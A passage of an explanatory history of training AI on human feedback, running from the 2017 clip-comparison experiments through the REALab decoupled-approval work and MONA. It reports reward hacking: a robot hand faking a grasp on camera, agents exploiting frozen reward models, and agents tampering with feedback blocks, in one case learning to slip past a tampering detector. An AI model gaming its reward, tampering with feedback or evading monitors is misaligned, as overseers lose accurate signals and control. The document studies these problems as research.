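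### Simulated robots and Atari games

Eight of the tasks involved simulated robots that had to run, swim, reach for a target or balance a pole, and seven were Atari games. Each had a reward function. When an agent trained on human answers, the researchers hid this function from it and used it only to measure its success. For comparison, they also trained agents on each task with the true reward and with synthetic answers from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. The contractors who gave the human answers got a description of one or two sentences for each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. For the Atari games, the researchers also told them to play for five minutes before comparing clips.

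On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward, though their progress was less steady. With 1,400 synthetic answers, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that typically comes before success, which guides the agent earlier. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task.

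The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned significantly better from people. The researchers had told the contractors to put standing upright ahead of moving fast. The hand-written reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. Since the contractors had been told what to look for, this result is better evidence about the instructions than about human judgement in general.

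The Atari games were harder, and contractors made 5,500 comparisons in each. Fifty million steps of training amount to over 900 hours of play at the speed of the clips, while the contractors spent about five hours judging clips. With synthetic answers, agents came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and eventually on Seaquest and Qbert. They improved at Space Invaders and Breakout but never matched it there. Human answers usually did about as well as the same number of synthetic answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic answers. The online version of the paper lists possible reasons for the shortfall, including mistakes, disagreements between contractors working on the same run, and bursts of labelling that concentrated too many answers on one stage of training.

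In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. Human answers worked better in Enduro, a racing game in which the agent scores by overtaking other cars. An agent driving at random almost never overtakes, so the program that gave synthetic answers, which could reward only actual points, was little help. People tended to prefer any clip in which the car seemed to be getting closer to overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers outperformed the standard algorithm trained on the true score. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, describe the Enduro result as superhuman and say that the system failed to work at all on a couple of games, naming Qbert and Breakout.

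Each of these human results comes from a single training run, whereas the synthetic results are averaged over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. Results in deep reinforcement learning can vary widely from run to run, so a small gap between human and synthetic results on one task may be due to chance. One author also supplied the human answers for two of the robot tasks because time was short. The broad finding that agents can learn from human answers is more secure, because they did so on most of the 15 tasks.

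### A backflip, and a hand that only seemed to grasp

The method is most useful where nobody has written a reward function. Christiano and colleagues taught three behaviours of this kind, giving the feedback themselves:

| Behaviour | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A one-legged robot does backflips | 900, in under an hour | Flips, lands upright and repeats |
| A two-legged robot runs on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Moves forward while standing on one leg |
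| A car in Enduro keeps level with other cars | About 1,300 | Stays almost exactly level for much of the time, but changes in the background confuse it |

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot practised the backflip for about 70 simulated hours, while a person spent less than an hour choosing clips. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, which worked but produced a much less elegant flip. Both versions depended on people who knew what a good backflip looked like, so the example shows that choosing clips was more convenient, but not that novices could do the same.

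The same account describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp an object from the feedback of a person who judged its attempts on video. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on camera. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

If a hand in front of the object looks like a grasp, people prefer that clip, the reward model gives it a high reward, and training makes the behaviour more frequent. The robot need not have planned to deceive anyone. More answers from the same camera angle would have strengthened the error, because people were sincerely judging what they could see. In earlier essays, Christiano had asked for an overseer who knows everything relevant that the agent knows. Here the judge did not know how far the hand was from the object.

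### Removing one part at a time

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed or changed them one by one, using synthetic answers. In the most revealing test, the offline version, they collected all the answers at the beginning instead of throughout training, fitted the reward model to them, and left it unchanged while the agent went on learning.

Offline training did badly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, because its training clips came from early play. As the agent improved, it reached situations unlike those in the clips, and the model's predictions became unreliable. Leike and colleagues explain that the model can then predict too much reward for something useless, and the agent learns to do it. If people keep being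 asked for feedback during training, they soon see clips of the long rallies and can prefer other behaviour. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback during training, not only before it.

The researchers also tested scores in place of comparisons by training the reward model to predict each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because rewards varied so much in size that the exact numbers were hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better. The researchers had chosen comparisons mainly because people found it easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. Comparisons may also avoid part of the problem that COACH addresses, because a trainer whose standards have risen can still say which of two clips is better.

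Clip length was a compromise, because a longer clip gave more information per answer but less per frame. On the robot tasks, agents learned much less from comparisons of single frames than from the same number of clip comparisons. Very short clips also saved hardly any time, because people needed a moment to understand what they were looking at. The researchers therefore chose roughly the shortest length at which people spent most of their time judging.

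The method for choosing questions was less successful. On some tasks, asking about the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most gave worse results than asking about random pairs. The researchers called this measure of uncertainty crude and left a better one to future work.

By then, computing and human time cost similar amounts. A day of Atari training cost about $25 in computing, and five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. According to the online version of the paper, further reducing the number of comparisons would bring diminishing returns. That was true of games that any adult can judge after five minutes of practice, but labelling costs far more when it requires an expert.

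### Demonstrations and frozen reward models

Comparisons can't teach an agent much about things it never does. If it explores at random and achieves nothing in any clip, people have nothing useful to choose between. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, addressed this by first training the agent to imitate recordings of an expert game tester, then improving it through comparisons as in the 2017 method. In some runs they also created comparisons automatically by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert's and marking the expert's as better.

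"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) combined demonstrations with preference comparisons and tested the method on nine games, using up to 6,800 comparisons per game, or about nine hours of labelling. The method beat pure imitation in seven games and reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores, comparisons alone led to no progress. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro because the expert played it relatively badly.

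For comparison, Ibarz and colleagues list the scores of a similar agent that learned from the same demonstrations and the game's true reward. The scores for the learned reward come from synthetic answers and include the automatic comparisons:

| Game | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 |
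| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

The learned reward led to lower scores in seven of the nine games. The gap was largest in Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface regularly for air. The agent never learned to surface, partly because it could gain more reward by shooting enemies until its air ran out than it lost when the game ended.

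Ibarz and colleagues then ran a stricter version of the offline test. They took reward models from the end of successful runs, froze them, and trained new agents on them from scratch. These models had learned from comparisons of skilled play as well as early play. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. In those three games, their predicted reward kept rising while their true score collapsed, because they had found behaviour that the model wrongly rewarded. A reward model that worked for one agent could therefore fail for another that explored differently.

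When comparisons continued during training, the team saw only temporary drops of this kind, mostly when the answers contained many errors. They concluded that continuing feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games. The restriction to Atari matters because a useless loop in a video game is easy to spot in a clip of less than two seconds. The judge missed the robot hand's fault, even in a system designed for continuing feedback, because it was not visible from the judge's viewpoint.

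Most of these experiments used synthetic answers. When human contractors supplied them instead, results were better only in Beamrider, similar in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of their answers, at or above the 5% that the error allowance implies. Such errors did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

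Another cause was that contractors judged clips by things the game did not score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractor marked down clips in which the character died, although dying costs no points, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, the contractor cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes gained by missing the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. Rewarding progress in a similar way had helped the agent in Enduro in 2017. Whether such feedback helps depends on what a strong optimiser can do with it, which the person giving it may not foresee. The results with human feedback again come from one run per game.

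Like the 2017 team, Ibarz and colleagues got no benefit from choosing pairs of clips by how much several reward models disagreed about them, so they went back to a single model and random pairs.

### How much feedback training needs in 2026

Most work on human feedback now concerns language models, where people compare two written responses to the same prompt instead of two clips. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) returned to the older questions of when to collect comparisons and which ones to collect. They trained a language model with nine billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. In the offline version, all comparisons were between responses from the original model. In the online version, the system updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons.

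Their best method also selected which responses to compare. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 responses. An ensemble of 100 small networks, attached to one large reward model, predicted which response would win in each possible pair, and the system requested a comparison for the pair on which the predictions varied most. This is essentially the method that had given disappointing results in the Atari games, with a much larger ensemble. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, it matched offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones, but that thousandfold gain is extrapolated from the curves, well beyond the data.

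The answers in this study came from a larger reward model that Google had trained on human feedback. The same model was also used to score the final results, though on new prompts. The tenfold reduction in questions is therefore good evidence that a system can learn one fixed and fairly complex set of preferences more efficiently. It is weaker evidence that the same would hold with people, who disagree with one another and may overlook the same flaws in training and in testing.

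A choice between two responses carries little information, so another way to reduce the number of judgments needed is to ask for more detail in each one. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had an expert, played by a stronger language model, critique responses in detail and score them. A weaker model learned to grade in the expert's place and supplied the reward during training. The expert periodically reviewed new responses, and the researchers updated the grader.

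Ye and Benton measured how much a model could improve with fewer expert reviews, compared with training it directly on the expert's scores. Qwen3-8B, a small model learning to write short stories, improved about 80% as much with up to 20 times fewer reviews, and just as much with 3 times fewer. Claude Haiku 4.5, learning to plan experiments in alignment research, improved just as much with 10 times fewer. Changing the grader's instructions without retraining it took even fewer reviews, but both models then improved at most about 35% as much.

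As in Pong, training against a grader that nobody updated failed. The expert's scores for the small model rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps. A grader that had learned only from the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 steps of every update, while one that had also learned from the written critiques stayed reliable much longer. Ye and Benton also tried choosing which responses to review by how much the grader's scores varied or how far they differed from the expert's. In the experiments that changed only the grader's instructions, this worked no better than choosing at random. Asghari and colleagues report a large gain from selecting questions, so the evidence on selection is still mixed.

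Ye and Benton studied only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. They also measured their savings in expert reviews, each of which includes a long written critique. A human expert would need far longer to write one than the three to five seconds a contractor spent comparing a pair of clips in 2017.

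## What the documents show about how the two lines met

Knox and Stone published TAMER six years before Christiano described Arthur, so training on human feedback was a precursor of approval-directed AI in the sense that it came first. Calling it a precursor could also mean that the earlier experiments influenced Christiano's proposal, or that they provided evidence that it could work. The texts of the time give no sign that TAMER influenced the proposal, but they show how Christiano got from an imaginary overseer to paid contractors comparing clips, and whose work he and his colleagues drew on.

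### An essay about expensive feedback

Neither of the essays that set out the approval-directed design appears to mention TAMER. In Arbital's copy of the 2014 essay, Christiano compares the version of Arthur that learns from examples with AIXI, a theoretical learner, rather than with any trained system. In the later *Concrete approval-directed agents*, also on Arbital, he names making the scheme work with existing technology as one of two research directions. He expected this work to change the design, perhaps until nothing of the original was left.

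Christiano discussed the practical side in *Efficient feedback*, which *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists in the same series as the approval essays. Arbital's copy has no date, but Christiano later dated his first post on the subject to 2015.

His example is a program that answers questions. Its developers could collect answers from people and train the program to reproduce them, but then a good answer that differs from the human one gets no credit. The program also learns to answer as a person would, even when it would do better with stiff, formulaic wording or by admitting that it doesn't know something obvious. In real conversations, users will respond to its peculiar mistakes with questions that rarely come up between people. If people instead score the program's own answers, these problems largely disappear. But the scores apply to one program at one stage of training, so someone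 has to score new answers whenever the program changes.

Christiano's main suggestion was to train a second program, an evaluator, to predict the human scores. The evaluator would train the first program while both continued to learn. He called this very straightforward in some sense, but suspected that it would be hard to make it work well. Most of what he proposed has a counterpart in the 2017 experiments:

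| | *Efficient feedback* | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting judgements | An evaluator learns alongside the program it scores | A reward model learns alongside the agent |
| Scores or comparisons | Undecided, but comparisons cope better with rising standards | Comparisons, mainly because people give them more consistently |
| Which cases to ask about | The most informative | Those on which several reward models disagree, which sometimes made results worse |
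| Feedback during training | Necessary, because the program's answers change | Necessary, because early answers alone gave poor results |
| Cost of feedback | An obstacle both to using such methods and to studying them | About the same as the cost of computing |
| Task | Answering questions in ordinary language | Simulated robots and Atari games |

Christiano's remark about rising standards anticipates COACH, although he was thinking of people who become stricter on purpose as a program improves.

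The essay closely matches the 2017 paper, and Christiano is the paper's first author, so the essay is very probably one of its sources. The match alone doesn't prove this, because most of the ideas were already in print. TAMER predicted trainers' feedback in 2008, and by 2012 APRIL and Wilson's method selected which comparisons to request. Someone who had never read the essay could have combined these ideas into something similar.

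Christiano names only one machine-learning paper in *Efficient feedback*, by Ross and Bagnell, from 2010. He cites it to show that a program learning to imitate people may have to ask them about situations that its own actions have led to. He calls active learning, in which a program chooses its own questions, a standard research problem, but gives no examples. Because the post cites so little, the absence of TAMER is weak evidence that Christiano hadn't heard of it. It is better evidence that he wasn't relying on TAMER's results, because an agent that learned Tetris from a few minutes of key presses would have been an obvious example to cite in an essay on using human feedback efficiently.

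### A list of experiments

In June 2016 the subject moved from a blog to a research agenda. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), including Christiano, described five problems that they thought researchers could already study by experiment. One of the five, scalable oversight, is how to train a system well when a proper evaluation of its work is too demanding to carry out often. For an office-cleaning robot, the proper evaluation might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours.

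"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" offered semi-supervised reinforcement learning as its main suggestion for scalable oversight. In this setup, the agent sees its reward for only a small fraction of its actions but has to do well on all of them. The simplest version trains a model to predict the reward and uses its predictions wherever the real reward is missing. A cleaning robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the user's detailed evaluation fairly well, and later that a check for visible dirt does too. A footnote credits much of this discussion to an informal essay by one of the paper's authors, on Christiano's blog.

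Amodei and colleagues also saw a possible safety benefit. An agent that is rarely told its true score has a reason to keep the more easily obtained signals informative, since it uses them to learn what will eventually earn approval. If it hid a mess under the rug, the user's first reaction would no longer help it learn this. The argument depends on the rare, detailed verdict being reliable. The simulated robot hand in the 2017 work had no such check, because the people judging it saw only the misleading camera view.

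The proposed experiments would begin with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with the reward shown in a random 10% of episodes. They would then move to Atari games, and then to tasks with more complex rewards, such as robot locomotion, where a person might supply the rewards directly. The 2017 experiments used the same kinds of task but hid the true reward completely.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is the best-documented link between the safety writing and the 2017 experiments. Amodei and Christiano worked on both that paper and the one reporting the experiments. Shane Legg of DeepMind commented on the first and was an author of the second. DeepMind's announcement of the results (2017) directs readers to *Concrete Problems*.

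Amodei and colleagues do not cite TAMER either. For learning from direct human feedback, they cite a 2014 paper on active reward learning by Christian Daniel and others, which also dealt with choosing what to ask a person. Peter Stone, who created TAMER with Knox, appears in their 170 references only as co-author of a survey on transferring skills between tasks.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds work on AI risk, supported both Christiano's blog and his part in *Concrete Problems*. *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) records a recommended grant of $50,000 for the project "Counterfactual Human Oversight". In his summary of the project, Christiano again raises the problem of cost, writing that meaningful human control becomes more limiting and expensive as AI becomes more capable.

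### January 2017

Owain Evans, then at Oxford, mentioned TAMER in a January 2017 talk, *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*. He listed rewards that a person provides during training as a third way to tell an agent what to do, after hand-written rewards and demonstrations. His examples were "TAMER, Active Reward Learning".

Evans then asks how to reduce the burden on the person. In his version of the problem, the agent decides at each step whether to look at its reward, and pays a fixed cost c for looking. It tries to maximise

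Σ (Rₜ − c·qₜ)

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and qₜ is 1 if the agent looks and 0 if it doesn't. The agent earns the reward either way, so looking is worth the cost only if the information will improve later choices. He also describes a way to prevent disasters during training. A person blocks dangerous actions and gives the agent a large negative reward for trying them, until a program has learned to recognise such actions and can take over. As in TAMER, the program learns to predict a person's judgement, but here it can stop an action before it happens.

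The same month, Christiano gave a talk called *Scalable AI control* (2017) about bootstrapping, which he had developed into a scheme called ALBA the year before. His slides include a few lines of code for a function named "hopefully_aligned_agent". They list three ways for a human expert to train the first, weak agent: demonstrations to copy, demonstrations from which to infer a reward, and feedback. The 2017 experiments can be seen as a test of training by feedback.

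Christiano said he wanted to produce safe versions of "whatever AI systems actually work" at little extra cost, because otherwise developers would be tempted to skimp on safety. The 2017 team followed this approach. When a reader complained that the published method contained a lot of unexplained "black magic", Amodei replied that the team had deliberately taken a standard reinforcement learner, added human feedback, and changed as little else as possible.

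Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, groups Evans, Christiano and Stuart Russell under "Value learning by human feedback". Safety researchers therefore had a common label for the subject by early 2017, and at least one of them connected it with TAMER. Evans named Jan Leike, who soon became an author of the 2017 paper, as a collaborator, and both Evans and Krakovna read drafts of that paper. Its authors could easily have learned about TAMER through these contacts, though they may already have known of it.

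### Debts in the 2017 paper

In their review of earlier work, Christiano and colleagues give TAMER one sentence of its own, saying that, like their own method, it learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings where an agent can learn the desired behaviour relatively quickly. They group it with COACH and a 2011 experiment on a prosthetic arm as work that uses real human feedback but has algorithms less similar to theirs. They object that COACH and the prosthetic arm experiment need a trainer present whenever the agent learns.

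"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) acknowledges drawing much more on research on learning from preferences than on TAMER. It describes its basic approach as the same as that of Akrour and colleagues, and its way of collecting feedback as much like that of Wilson and colleagues. Its method for choosing questions resembles that of Daniel and others, and it suggests a paper by Krueger, Leike, Evans and Salvatier as a guide to a better one. The 2017 method therefore grew out of earlier machine-learning research, but more from systems that compared attempts than from TAMER, which used feedback given by key press.

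*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* cites Bostrom, Russell and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for its concern about misaligned objectives. It cites none of Christiano's essays, although he was its first author. The reference list alone would suggest that TAMER had at least a small connection with the experiments and that the approval-directed proposal had none. However, the paper does use a term from the essays when it calls the person who compares clips a "human overseer".

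By late 2018 the technique was part of alignment research. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) presents a general approach to alignment with two parts, learning a reward function from a user's feedback and training an agent on that reward. Its description of the problem draws on earlier safety writing, including work by Amodei and by Christiano.

Christiano's proposal could not have influenced most of TAMER's development, because Knox and Stone had designed the system and worked out their case for myopic learning before he published it in December 2014. COACH appeared in 2017, so its designers could have read his essays, but they justified their method by how people train animals and virtual dogs. Evans was also working with David Abel of Brown University, where Michael Littman, one of COACH's designers, taught. This is a possible personal connection, but working at the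 same university is not evidence that safety ideas influenced the design.

### What Christiano remembered

In 2023, Christiano explained why he had worked on human feedback. He recalled that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many in alignment, thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. They therefore had little interest in the deeper difficulties, such as actions whose consequences people can't evaluate, or a system that behaves well until it can cause serious harm. He wanted to get the simple version working so that people would study those difficulties and try to fix them.

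Christiano recorded his memories six years later, which makes them weaker evidence than texts of the time, but older texts support much of his account. In *Efficient feedback*, he described the cost of human involvement as a serious obstacle to experiments on controlling AI. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, he predicted that mainstream researchers would take up more abstract approaches only if they became convinced that simple ones had fatal problems. His memory is the only evidence for what he says other researchers believed. If he is right, TAMER's success had done little to persuade them that human feedback was practical for modern systems.

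He also recalls, and his recollection is the only source for this, that he considered using only synthetic feedback to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers. Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, convinced him that starting with real people would be more compelling. The published paper reports both kinds of feedback, which is consistent with his account. The advice affected the results, because a program that always chooses the higher score would never have mistaken a hand in front of an object for a grasp.

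Christiano wanted to move to language models next. In mid-2017 he tried a small prototype with Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, using an older type of neural network, but the results weren't promising enough to expand. That year he also presented *Learning from Human Feedback* (2017) at a workshop on aligned AI at NIPS, a major machine-learning conference. He hoped to have a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification, in which AI assistants help the human judge, by the end of that year. He later said both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

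Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and built a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019. Irving was also interested in debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. After he left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team, a role Filan mentioned when introducing him in a 2021 interview. Some of the team's members then began to apply learning from human feedback to OpenAI's products. The running example in *Efficient feedback* was a program that answers questions, so Christiano's move from video games to language was a return to the kind of task he had started with.

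### Whether the work sped up commercial AI

Some people concerned about AI risk think this research did more harm than good. If training on human feedback makes models more useful, it also makes them more profitable and attracts money to an industry these critics would like to slow down. In reply to Christiano's account, one critic argued that human feedback was almost the only real difference between GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and ChatGPT, its hugely popular 2022 chatbot. On this view, ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had about the same effect as an extra $10 billion of investment in AI.

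Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved considerably since GPT-3, and that most people hadn't noticed until OpenAI offered it in a form anyone could use. He thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that other developers would have adopted human feedback once it mattered commercially. He made what he called a wild guess that his own work on feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

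Christiano and the critic came closer to agreeing on the size of ChatGPT's effect. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic thought 8 to 16 weeks was more likely. These estimates are for the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, and the two still disagreed about how much of its success was due to human feedback.

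The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in early 2023 for hostile replies and had apparently not been trained on human feedback. Another participant replied that the chatbot also repeated itself a lot, which some other models trained without such feedback didn't do, and that this suggested Microsoft had trained it badly. This one case can't show whether the hostility came from the lack of human feedback or from otherwise bad training.

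The history of TAMER and COACH gives some support to Christiano's claim that others would have done the work. Researchers with no evident safety motive had been training agents on human feedback for years, and both COACH and Deep TAMER appeared in 2017. But these researchers worked on games and robots, and their papers don't show how soon anyone would have applied the idea to large language models. The critic noted that in the year and a half before ChatGPT, Anthropic was the only leading developer besides OpenAI to have set up such training, and that many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

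If other developers would soon have done the same work, starting early did little harm but also gave safety researchers little extra time. Christiano defends starting early on the grounds that researchers needed a working basic method before they could study its failures and build improvements such as debate. He conceded that most of these improvements had not worked well on models as small as GPT-3. He had expected some of them to show interesting results on much smaller models, and said he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He called this the most convincing argument that the early work had made little difference, since researchers could have waited for others to develop the basic method and spent the time on approaches that already worked on small models.

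## Decoupled approval and MONA: training on approval of single steps

Christiano argued that an agent guided by its overseer's opinion of each action would have little reason to manipulate the overseer. Researchers at DeepMind tested this idea with two training methods, decoupled approval in 2020 and MONA in 2025. In both projects, they gave agents a way to cheat and compared ordinary reinforcement learners with agents that learned from approval of single steps.

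### Feedback that an agent can corrupt

In most reinforcement learning experiments, an agent can't interfere with its reward, because the simulator calculates it outside the simulated world. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) expect this separation to become unrealistic as agents do more work for people. Their example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy. The user's ratings then go up, although the user might never have agreed to this at the start.

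Kumar and colleagues call such interference tampering. To study it, they define a "corrupt feedback" decision process, in which each step runs as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and sends its supervisor a query k, which can be a question about any action.
2. The supervisor answers with true feedback, δ(s, k).
3. The action leads to a new state, s′.
4. The agent receives c(s′, k, δ), where the function c describes how conditions in the new state distort the answer. If nothing has interfered with the feedback, c leaves it unchanged.

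The process also has a true reward, which the experimenters use to score the agent.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a supervisor's approval of actions as the feedback. If the supervisor prefers action a₁ to a₂ in state s, then the approval δ(s, a₁) is higher than δ(s, a₂). A policy is approval-optimal if it earns the highest possible expected δ in every state, where δ is the supervisor's true opinion, not the number that reaches the agent. The supervisor is supposed to have already considered the long-term consequences, so the agent uses a discount factor of 0, as TAMER does.

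Myopia alone does not stop an agent from tampering with its feedback. In the smallest test by Uesato and colleagues, an agent has two actions. The supervisor rates the good one 1 and the bad one 0, but taking the bad one adds 10 to the next rating the agent receives. If the agent asks for a rating of each action as it takes it, it receives 1 for the good action and 10 for the bad one. It therefore learns to take the bad action even though it considers only the next rating.

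### Asking about one action while taking another

One remedy is to have the supervisor rate each action before the agent carries it out, as Christiano suggested. But then the agent has to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait by drawing two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one of them, a, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, k.

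In the two-action example, suppose the agent still chooses by a coin toss. Half the time it takes the bad action, which adds 10 to the rating, so ratings are inflated by 5 points on average, whichever action the agent asks about. The average rating is 1 + 5 = 6 for the good action and 0 + 5 = 5 for the bad one. The good action is rated 1 point higher, the same difference as in the supervisor's true opinion.

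If d is the feedback that the agent receives, the update is:

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇log π(k|s)

This is COACH's basic update, except that the feedback raises or lowers the probability of the action the agent asked about, which may differ from the action it took.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount, c, to the rating of every query. The average update, apart from the step size, is then:

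E[(δ + c) · ∇log π(k|s)] = E[δ · ∇log π(k|s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k|s)]

The average splits this way because c depends on the action taken, and the agent drew k separately. The last factor is zero for the same reason that V(s) drops out in COACH's proof. The remaining term is the update the agent would have made from untampered approval. If the agent asked about the action it was taking, c would vary with k and would not cancel.

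Uesato and colleagues also built a version based on Q-learning, in which the incentive to tamper can easily return. When the agent happens to favour the bad action, it both takes that action and asks about it more often. Over training, questions about the bad action therefore tend to coincide with inflated ratings, even though at each step the agent chooses which action to take and which to ask about independently. They corrected this by scaling each update in inverse proportion to how often the agent asks that question. In 100 runs of the two-action example, the corrected version settled on the good action in 98, the uncorrected version in 15, and ordinary approval learning in none.

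The proof's assumption about tampering is strong, and Uesato and colleagues accept that it will often fail in practice. It rules out what they call self-aggrandising actions, which raise only their own ratings. In Christiano's example, showing Hugh the argument that "hacks" him is such an action. With the ratings used earlier, Hugh's average answers follow the same two formulas as Arthur's estimates, except that p is now how often the agent actually shows him the argument. If the agent shows it less than half the time, it learns to show it less often, but above one half it learns to show it more often. Decoupling therefore helps only if the agent starts below one half. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that their method can tolerate self-aggrandising actions as long as the agent rarely tries them.

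### Apples and movable blocks

The researchers ran a harder test in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the feedback is a physical object. Two blocks on the floor store each number as the distance between them, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts all later ones.

In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a room with a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The approval came from a neural network trained on the task with secure rewards. This network had no information about the blocks and did not penalize the agent for touching them. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored number was ever off by more than 10.

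| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

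The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Tampering fell to the same level with the policy-gradient version of decoupled approval, which uses the update above. Each result averages only two training runs, but the approval agents' tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs.

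Myopia accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. Agents that learned from approval without decoupling did not seek out chances to tamper. They collected apples as intended until they came across a block, threw it for a high rating, and went back to the apples. In a simpler task, the researchers used an approver that had learned to disapprove of tampering. All the approval agents, with or without decoupling, tampered in 3% of episodes or fewer, compared with 68% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Decoupling therefore matters most when an agent is likely to come across a chance to tamper and the approver won't recognise the tampering.

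The detector, another neural network, penalised the agent for suspected tampering and ended the episode if its confidence was high enough. It caught every episode with tampering when the agent had not trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to shift the two blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes.

These experiments tested whether an agent would corrupt good feedback, but did not test whether people can supply it. The approver was accurate by design and answered questions throughout about 100 million steps of training. A person would also find decoupled questions harder, since they concern actions whose results nobody sees. Uesato and colleagues leave both problems to later work.

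"Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval" draws on both lines of research. It builds on Christiano's essays, thanks him for extensive discussions, and credits TAMER with helping to show that approval is a practical form of feedback. Its approval agents without decoupling apply TAMER's approach to deep reinforcement learning.

### MONA: no reward from later steps

Decoupled approval addresses agents that corrupt their judge's feedback. An agent can also mislead a judge whose feedback arrives intact, by following a plan the judge doesn't understand. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) focuses on plans that need several steps to work. It defines a multi-step reward hack as a plan that earns a high total reward for something undesired and depends on at least two steps, none of which would have been enough on its own.

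The usual response is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward, but this fails once people can no longer recognise the behaviour as bad. Farquhar and colleagues point to a 2016 game in which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players thought was a blunder but that proved to be brilliant. Winning at Go is well defined, so a baffling move that wins is a good one, but when the reward is imperfect, the overseer may not be able to tell whether a baffling strategy that scores well is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the reward.

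MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary learner chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards that it expects afterwards. A MONA agent chooses:

a = argmax [R(s, a) + F(s, a)]

Here R is the immediate reward and F is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later, made without seeing what the action leads to. For the can robot, stepping into the bare corridor has an R of 0, but an overseer who knows about the four cans can give it an F of 3.6. The robot takes the step because the overseer expects it to help later, not because earlier robots found cans that way.

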